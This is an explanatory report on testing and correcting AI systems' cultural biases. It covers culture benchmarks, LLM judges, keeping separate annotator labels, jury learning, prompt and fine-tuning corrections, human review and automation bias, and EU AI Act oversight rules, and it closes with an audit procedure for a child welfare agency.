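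*CultureForest* (2026) shows how much question format affects stronger models' scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the appropriate behaviour from a list 96% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 92% of the time. When they had to judge each option separately, they got every option right for only 51% and 53% of the questions, respectively. Scores this low can occur even when a model judges most options correctly. A model that judged each of four options correctly 85% of the time, independently, would get all four right only 52% of the time (0.85⁴). The differences between countries are more worrying, as GPT-5.2's scores for its best and worst countries were 46 points apart in the harder format.

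Good results on both NormAd and *CultureForest* are weaker evidence than they appear, because both use the Cultural Atlas and would repeat any mistake in it. Bad results can also mislead. *CulturALL* (2026) excludes every question that all 15 of its model set-ups answered correctly, so low scores are partly a result of its design. Such a test is useful for comparing models, but it cannot show how often a system will go wrong in ordinary use.

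Translating an English test creates another problem, because the translation keeps the customs of the original. In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) give the example of a story set at Thanksgiving, which makes little sense as a test of Korean moral judgement. They had a model adapt American dilemmas to five other languages, and native speakers then revised the results and discarded situations that did not fit. *MET* still treats each language as one culture, so its Spanish version cannot separate the norms of Spain from those of Mexico.

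### Looking for violations in conversation

People are more likely to ask a chatbot how to be a good guest in Cairo than whether Michael's behaviour was acceptable, and a model may wrongly advise them to finish everything on the plate. In *Cultural Compass*, Cheng and colleagues developed a way to look for such mistakes in open conversation.

Some researchers first classify each norm by where and when it applies, whether it concerns speech, behaviour or belief, how people express it and what makes people follow it. They also separate norms between people from norms for the AI system's own conduct. For example, a chatbot gets a norm between people wrong if it advises a guest to finish the plate where doing so is rude, and it breaks a norm for its own conduct if it pries into a Canadian user's personal wealth.

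For each norm, the researchers generate 40 prompts that vary in what the user wants, whether the country is named and how the norm comes up. Some prompts have nothing to do with the norm. One model answers the prompts, a second identifies the relevant norms, and another model check determines whether the answer broke any. In a trial with NormAd's norms, the violation rate for norms between people was 22% for Gemini 2 Flash, 15% for GPT-4o and 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when the prompt named no country. Naming the country lowered Gemini's rate to 16% but raised Claude's to 7%. All three models had lower rates for countries such as the United States and Sweden than for China and South Korea.

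These figures depend on the accuracy of the models that did the checking, and Cheng and colleagues had not compared the models' judgments with those of human experts. *JuICE* (2026) gives reason to doubt that accuracy. Its 44 native speakers marked cultural and language errors in 1,050 answers written for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. No model found more than 48% of the errors that people had found. The models often missed errors of association, such as a story that described jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesians connect it with funerals. Giving the models a list of error types with examples helped.

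A judge that misses half the errors in every country can still show which country a model serves worst, but one that misses more errors in some countries than in others can rank them wrongly. If a model breaks norms in 15% of its answers about Sweden and 25% of those about Korea, but the judge catches 60% of the Swedish violations and 30% of the Korean ones, the audit will report 9% for Sweden and 7.5% for Korea. Using a judge from another company may not solve this, because Eriksson and colleagues found that models tend to misjudge cultural differences in the same scenarios, with a correlation of 0.77 between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

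### Keeping every annotator's answer

Most of these test sets have one correct answer per question, even where people disagree. Pairs of workers who checked NormAd agreed on 73% of their judgements, but each of its stories has a single label. *JuICE* included an error only if every human validator accepted it, which excluded careless complaints but also any offence that only some readers would notice.

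A test can keep each annotator's answer along with some information about the annotator. Suppose 20 people from the modest applicant's community and 20 from outside it judge whether her interview answer is evasive. Six of the first group and 16 of the second say yes. The majority label is therefore "evasive", by 22 votes to 18, and a system that gives the same label is scored as correct. Separating the answers by group shows that the system agrees with 80% of the outsiders but only 30% of the people from her community.

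Keeping each annotator's answers separate can also help distinguish a minority norm from carelessness, provided the same people judge several similar cases. If 30% of annotators dissent on each of two cases at random, about 9% will dissent on both. If the dissenters hold a different norm, close to 30% will. This method costs more because each case needs many annotators, and it can't reveal a norm that none of them holds. It also doesn't settle whose answer the system should follow.

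### Asking the people affected

All these methods test what a system does with the information it receives. If an agency's form has a box for "parent at home" but none for an aunt next door, every test case drawn from its files will leave out the aunt, even though the child's mother could quickly point out the omission.

Workshops give affected people a chance to find these failures before a system is in use. MIT Media Lab hosts a set of AI Blindspot cards for such discussions, covering the stages from planning to monitoring. One card covers variables that stand in for a protected characteristic, another covers the developer's choice of success measure, and a third covers the need for public participation at every step. A child welfare agency could invite parents, grandparents and caseworkers, show them its form and its definition of "neglect", and ask which families each would misdescribe.

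A workshop produces a list of concerns, but someone still has to test how common they are. The list also depends on who attends. Parents who fear the agency may stay away, and elders may speak for younger women who disagree with them. Separate sessions and anonymous comments would help. People also have little reason to take part if the developer has already signed the contract and nothing they say can change the design.

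### Appeals, overrides and silence

Once a system is in use, appeals and complaints can reveal errors that nobody thought to test for. In his complaints, Jeffrey Ewert questioned whether Canada's prison tools worked for Indigenous people, which he could do because he knew which tests the staff had used. A job applicant who receives only a rejection may not know that software scored her interview, so she can't challenge the score and may conclude that she interviewed badly.

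Complaint counts can mislead an agency about where a tool makes the most errors. For example, a tool might assess two groups of 1,000 applicants each. In the first group, it wrongly rejects 50 people. Half of them know about the tool, and a fifth of those complain, making five complaints. In the second, it wrongly rejects 200, but only a fifth know about the tool and a tenth of those complain, making four. The second group has four times as many errors but fewer complaints. Language barriers, legal costs and fear of officials can widen this gap between errors and complaints.

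Overrides, in which staff reject a system's recommendation, can reveal a failure even when the affected person is unaware of it. If caseworkers overrule the tool unusually often when grandparents are raising a child, it may be assessing those families wrongly. But staff who share the tool's blind spot will not overrule it, and others may be too busy or too worried about blame to do so. A low override rate can mean that the tool is right or that nobody is checking it.

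To address both problems, reviewers who know the relevant norms can check a random sample of decisions that nobody contested. The sample has to be large enough to detect uncommon errors. If reviewers find no errors in 60 cases, the true error rate could still be about 5%, because at that rate about one in 20 samples of that size would contain no errors.

### A procedure for an agency

A child welfare agency that wants to use a screening tool could combine these methods as follows.

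1. List the words in the decision that depend on norms, such as "neglectful" and "adequate supervision", and write down which facts staff use to apply them.
2. Name the communities whose cases the tool will judge, and decide whose judgement will count as correct for each word. Record the reasons for that choice.
3. Ask people from those communities to review the form, the definitions and the measure of success, and add missing facts before testing.
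4. Collect past cases from each community. Have several people who know its norms judge each one directly, and keep their separate answers.
5. Decide how large an error would stop the tool's use, and who has the authority to stop it, before anyone sees the results.
6. Run the tool exactly as staff would use it. Report its errors for each community, then change single cues and whole styles of description to look for causes.
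7. After launch, tell families that a tool was involved and how to challenge the decision. Record overrides with reasons, review random uncontested cases and repeat the tests whenever the tool, the form or the population changes.

The threshold in step 5 depends on the number of cases as well as on the harm. With 200 cases from each of two communities and error rates around 20%, chance could easily produce a gap of up to eight points. The agency could use a rule to stop at a gap of ten points, but to stop at five it would need about 500 cases from each community. It may never have that many from a small community, and would then have to rely more on close review of individual cases.

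The agency should also have its staff judge the same cases without the tool. If the tool is wrong in 25% of a community's cases and the staff are wrong in 35%, stopping the tool would harm more families than it protected. A fixed limit on the error rate is still useful, because a tool that is wrong in 60% of a community's cases should not be screening them even if the staff are no better.

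## Which corrections work?

When an audit finds that a tool misjudges a community's cases, its developer can collect better labels, retrain the model, change the prompt or have people review the decisions. The agency can also stop using the tool. Researchers have measured the effects of most of these corrections, but mainly on ratings of online comments and answers to value surveys, and rarely on real decisions about jobs or families.

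### Labels from the people concerned

The simplest correction is to ask people who know a community's norms to judge directly whether each case breaks one. In the experiment with invented dress codes and forum rules, this avoided the excess violations found when people were asked only about facts. It takes a modest amount of work. If five people each spend three minutes on each of 2,000 cases, the total is 500 hours, or about three months for one full-time employee.

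Recruiting a representative sample of the public may not be enough to protect a minority, though. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) used 16,221 Americans' judgements about whether to remove comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan to simulate moderation by teams of 20 with different mixes of people. For each comment, they picked one team member who had rated it and applied that person's decision. They then measured how much of the toxicity perceived by each group had been removed.

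As men's share of the moderation team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. When the team matched the US population, Black users and lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) users still got the least protection. LGB users got as much protection as others only when LGB people made up about 40% of the team, or about 70% when a majority of five moderators decided each comment. LGB and other respondents wanted to remove nearly the same share of comments (33% and 31%), so the gap probably exists because they objected to different comments.

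The simulation did not include the harm to people whose comments were removed, so it doesn't show that 40% would be the right share. But a developer who wants a minority's labels to affect the outcome may have to keep them separate or give them extra weight, and defend that choice.

Ordinary validation can then undo the correction. Developers often test whether a model agrees with annotators about as well as another annotator would. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulated such a test with a larger and a smaller group of annotators. A model that ignored the smaller group passed, while one that faithfully followed it rarely did. A developer who retrains a tool for a minority therefore needs to validate it against that minority's labels.

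### Predicting each annotator separately

A developer can also train a model to predict each annotator's answers separately and decide later how to combine them. *QuMATL* (2025) found that predicting individual answers and then taking a vote worked better overall than training on the majority label, even when the goal was to predict that label.

The method needs plenty of labels from each person. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) found that models performed poorly for annotators who had labelled few items, and tried training one model for each cluster of annotators who tended to agree. Another option is to put examples in a language model's prompt. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a model prompted this way could effectively predict a particular annotator's labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes the LeWiDi competition, in which teams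 had to predict both the spread of labels for each text and each annotator's own label.

Developers cannot make up for a missing community by giving a model demographic details about its members, so they have to recruit annotators from it. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a Llama model on labels from five tasks, including judging politeness and offensiveness. Adding each annotator's age, gender, race and education helped a little, but adding a number that identified the annotator helped much more. The demographic details helped mainly when an annotator's combination of them was unique and so also identified the individual. Neither kind of information gave any real benefit for annotators who were absent from the training data.

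### A jury with allocated seats

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) turns predictions about individual annotators into decisions. Its model estimates how every annotator in a dataset would label a new item, based on the text, the annotator's past labels and the groups the annotator belongs to. The developer allocates seats on a jury, for example six to women and six to men. The software fills the seats at random with matching annotators, predicts their votes and combines the votes into a verdict. It repeats this with many juries, gives the verdict of the median jury and reports how many juries disagreed.

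Suppose a jury of 12 must decide whether the modest applicant's interview answer is evasive, and that this verdict needs seven votes. The model predicts that 30% of annotators from her community would call the answer evasive, compared with 80% of other annotators. The verdict then depends on the seats:

| Seats for her community | Seats for others | Average votes for "evasive" | Juries that find the answer evasive |
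|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 8.6 | 93% |
| 6 | 6 | 6.6 | 53% |
| 7 | 5 | 6.1 | 39% |

When the groups have equal seats, the verdict against her narrowly stands, and one more seat for her community reverses it. The predictions about individual annotators are the same in every row, so only the choice of jury changes the verdict. The software can also search for the smallest change that would reverse a verdict, which would show an employer with a six–six jury that this decision depends on a single seat.

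The original tests used 107,620 online comments that annotators had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gave one answer for everyone. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to choose juries. The proportion of non-White members on these juries was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators, and the juries changed 14% of the classifications. The choice of jury therefore matters in practice, but these results don't show that the new classifications were better.

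Later results are more mixed. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compared jury learning with other methods on five datasets, one of which contained ratings of conversations between doctors and patients. Jury learning often came second, but it did much worse on toxicity, on what appears to be the same collection of comments as in the original tests. Only 40% of the toxicity annotators appeared in both the training and test data, compared with at least 85% in the other datasets. This may explain the poor result, since such models do little to improve predictions for annotators absent from the training data. The paper's own method, which routes each prediction through specialised parts of a network according to the annotator's demographic group, did best on toxicity but worse where groups differed little.

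### Advice and yes-or-no decisions

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model could represent people who disagree. The model could present the whole range of reasonable answers (Overton pluralism), adopt a particular view on request (steerable pluralism), or give each answer as often as people in some population would (distributional pluralism). *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this research, adds that developers should state whose judgements define success, such as those of a whole country or one group within it.

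Presenting a range of reasonable answers suits requests for advice. If a user asks how to describe a successful project, a chatbot could offer a modest draft and an assertive one and explain how interviewers might react to each. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a single small model to present several views, which earlier work had done by combining a main model with separate models for different communities. The main danger is false balance, in which a model gives a fringe view as much space as a well-supported one, so somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable.

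Matching the population's distribution of views would be a bad way to make yes-or-no decisions. If 70% of people would reject an applicant and 30% would accept her, a tool that did this would reject about 70 of 100 identical applicants and accept the rest. It is usually better for the model to adopt a specified view, such as an employer's written policy, which people can then criticise. The distribution is still useful information. A caseworker who learns that 40% of local parents would accept a childcare arrangement knows more than one who sees only the word "neglectful".

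Comparing verdicts is not enough to show that a model has adopted a policy. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that, in one kind of organisational decision, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the organisation's. Two such models could reach different verdicts in a case the test left out.

### Naming the culture in the prompt

The easiest correction is to add a sentence to the prompt. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, told five OpenAI models to answer ten survey questions as an average person from each of 107 countries and territories. They placed the answers on a map with two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. They then measured how far the answers were from each country's real position.

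Naming the country in the prompt reduced the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and that country's from 2.42 to 1.57, and improved the match for 71% of countries. Jordan's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. GPT-4o's default answers were already very close to Finland's, but naming Finland increased the distance from 0.20 to 2.43.

Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with five open-weight models and had software search for better instructions. They checked those instructions on countries left out of the search. The best automatic instructions beat a plain country prompt for every model except Llama 3.3, for which the plain prompt worked best. Llama 4's average distance was 2.82 with no country, 2.01 with the plain prompt and 0.82 with the best automatic instructions. Results for some countries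 were still poor.

These results look much better than those for everyday norms, where recent models given the country hardly improved on a single world average. The difference may arise because the map reduces each country to two numbers based on broad topics such as happiness, authority and national pride. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) likewise reports that models did best on religiosity and gender roles, with persistent gaps on trust in institutions and democratic values. Jordan's 0.36 therefore does not show an employer that a country prompt will reveal how Jordanian applicants talk about success.

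### When the prompt produces a stereotype

Naming a culture can also make answers more stereotyped. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) tested models in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. The models answered questions about local life much better when told where the user lived than when only the local language was used. But this information also made the stories they wrote more alike and, according to a model used as a judge, more stereotyped. The increase in similarity was small. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.317 to 0.324, where 1 means identical.

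Developers with access to a model's internals can avoid some of this. Veselovsky and colleagues measured how much a model's internal activity changed, on average, when they added cultural context, then added that difference to the model's activity while it answered an ordinary prompt. The answers became more local without losing variety, and were less stereotyped than answers to a prompt that named the culture. Employers who rent a commercial model usually can't do this.

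A model given a person's profile may still stereotype that person. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the age, education, occupation and other details of 1,000 survey respondents and compared the models' answers with each person's own. The profiles improved the match for five of the seven models. GPT-5.1's average correlation with people's real answers rose from 0.58 to 0.61. But for 81% of the people, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the typical answers of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. If a randomly chosen member of the same group had answered instead of GPT-5.1, the figure would be about 50%.

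Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping. A careful forecaster with only a profile would do the same, because a group's typical answer is the safest guess about a stranger. The harm comes from treating the guess as knowledge of the person. When the researchers replaced the profile with an invented conversation that revealed the person's details gradually, the 81% fell to 32%. But GPT-5.1's correlation with people's real answers also fell, to between 0.54 and 0.57, which was lower than with no information at all.

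Adding a demographic profile can even make a model less accurate about the judgements of the group it describes. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models' ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness in texts with the spread of ratings from real annotators. With no profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of White, college-educated annotators. Adding a profile moved the instruction-tuned models towards the ratings of majority groups but away from those of minority groups. An employer who tells a model to judge as a member of a minority group may therefore get a less accurate picture of that group's judgements than if the model had no profile.

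Asking models for better reasoning also has mixed results. *SOCIALGAZE* (Vijjini, Menon and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 set out each side's actions before judging personal disputes from a Reddit forum. The model then blamed the narrator in 24% of cases instead of 51%, much closer to the forum's 16%, but biases by gender and age remained. Lee and colleagues had three small models pick the relevant moral principles before deciding a dilemma. The average score rose by 0.8 points for one model but fell by 0.5 and 3.5 points for the other two.

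### Retraining on local data

Training helped where the two-step prompt alone had failed. Lee and colleagues trained the same three models on reasoning in six languages and then used the prompt again. All three beat their original average scores, by 4.2, 3.0 and 0.6 points, and one gained 12.9 points on the Malay dilemmas. But Gemma, the model with the smallest gain, began giving a clear yes or no too often, and did worse on a test that included ambiguous cases.

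The training data came from dilemmas generated by a model, not from local people. Each dilemma included a character whose stated values determined the right answer. The experiment shows that training can improve how a small model applies stated values, which is different from learning how people in Malaysia would judge.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) summarises CultureLLM, a 2024 project whose developers took 50 items from the World Values Survey, generated variations on them and fine-tuned models for nine cultures. These models did about 8 to 9% better than GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro and came close to GPT-4. The approach is cheap, but rewording survey items adds no new facts about a society. All three comparison models are also now old.

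Fine-tuning can also do harm quickly, as the experiment with inverted Reddit rules showed. Local data can contain local prejudices, such as an employer's preference for higher-caste surnames. A developer should test a retrained model on the community as a whole and on the people whom the local majority treats badly.

### Asking the public to write the rules

Besides collecting local data on how people judge cases, developers can ask people which principles a model should follow. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. They then trained a model on principles supported by groups with different opinions. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) compares this model with one trained on Anthropic's own principles. The model trained on the public's principles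 showed less social bias in nine categories and was equally good at language and maths.

Public input can therefore change a model's behaviour without reducing its ability. But selecting principles that opposing groups support leaves out many of the disputes that care workers and judges face. A thousand Americans cannot represent people in other countries, and someone still has to decide how a principle such as "treat people fairly" applies to an aunt next door.

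### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Many organisations rely on a person to catch a system's mistakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people choose between job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. People chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations favoured one race, people's choices did too. When the bias was severe, they followed the recommendations about 90% of the time.

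More accurate software can make reviewers less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard had 181 professional recruiters assess CVs with help from an AI tool. Recruiters with a better tool put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with a worse one.

The evidence from Allegheny County is more encouraging, because call staff there appear to have narrowed racial gaps by overruling the screening tool. They could read the details of each report and had their own reasons to disagree. In the University of Washington experiment, by contrast, the competing candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI seemed to have no downside.

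Combining human and model judgements gave the best estimates of American norms, but a reviewer who copies the tool adds nothing. An employer can reduce copying by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the tool's. The employer can also insert cases with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

### Passing cases to a person

Reviewing every decision is expensive, so a system can pass only uncertain cases to people. For example, a tool that decides 1,000 cases might be right in 90% of the 800 clear ones and 60% of the 200 uncertain ones, for a total of 160 errors. If reviewers decide the uncertain cases and are right 75% of the time, the total falls to 130. If they copy the tool's answer in a random half of those cases, the total falls only to 145.

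This rule misses blind spots, because a tool can be wrong even when its confidence is high. The invented hiring system gave the modest applicant a score of about 21, and the cut-off was 40. If the employer referred only applicants with scores between 35 and 45 to a recruiter, the recruiter would never see her application.

Predicted disagreement is a better reason to refer a case to a person. An employer using jury learning could refer any case in which at least a quarter of the simulated juries, or a jury from the applicant's own community, would reverse the verdict. An agency without such a model could refer every case of a certain type, such as neglect reports about children whom relatives help to raise. Either rule works only if someone has already identified the community or the type of case that the tool gets wrong.

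### Reasons, appeals and the EU AI Act

People who receive reasons for a decision can correct errors that no reviewer would notice. The mother of the nine-year-old could tell the agency about the aunt, but she may not think to do so unless the agency tells her that it counted the child as unsupervised. Her appeal must also reach someone with the authority to change the decision and the time to consider what she says.

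European law requires some of these corrections. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, when an organisation is allowed to make a significant decision by computer alone, the person affected can usually contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, asylum and the courts.

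Under Article 14 of the Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, covering the system's role and the main elements of each decision.

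The oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The hiring experiments suggest that even then, training and formal authority may not be enough, because a reviewer who knows about over-reliance and can overrule a tool can still agree with nearly everything it recommends.

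### Leaving the decision to people

An agency can also decide not to automate. The argument for this is strongest when important facts are rarely recorded in the file, because better labels, prompts and training cannot supply them. It is also strong when a rule does not settle a case or the community is deeply divided. In asylum cases, officials could not tell whether a correction had worked, because wrong refusals are seldom discovered. A small community may also have too few cases to test a correction.

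Interview scoring is easier to defend because a firm with 50,000 applicants cannot interview everyone, can sometimes check its choices against later job performance, and can invite a rejected applicant back. The firm should still compare the tool's errors with its recruiters' errors before choosing between the tool and the recruiters.

Organisations can automate part of the work without scoring anyone. Software could transcribe an asylum interview, flag a date that may need converting from the Ethiopian calendar, or remind a caseworker to ask who else looks after a child. People would still have to check the transcript. If the caseworker's agency later considered a screening tool, it could test the tool on better records, because they would include notes about the aunts and grandmothers who help look after children.
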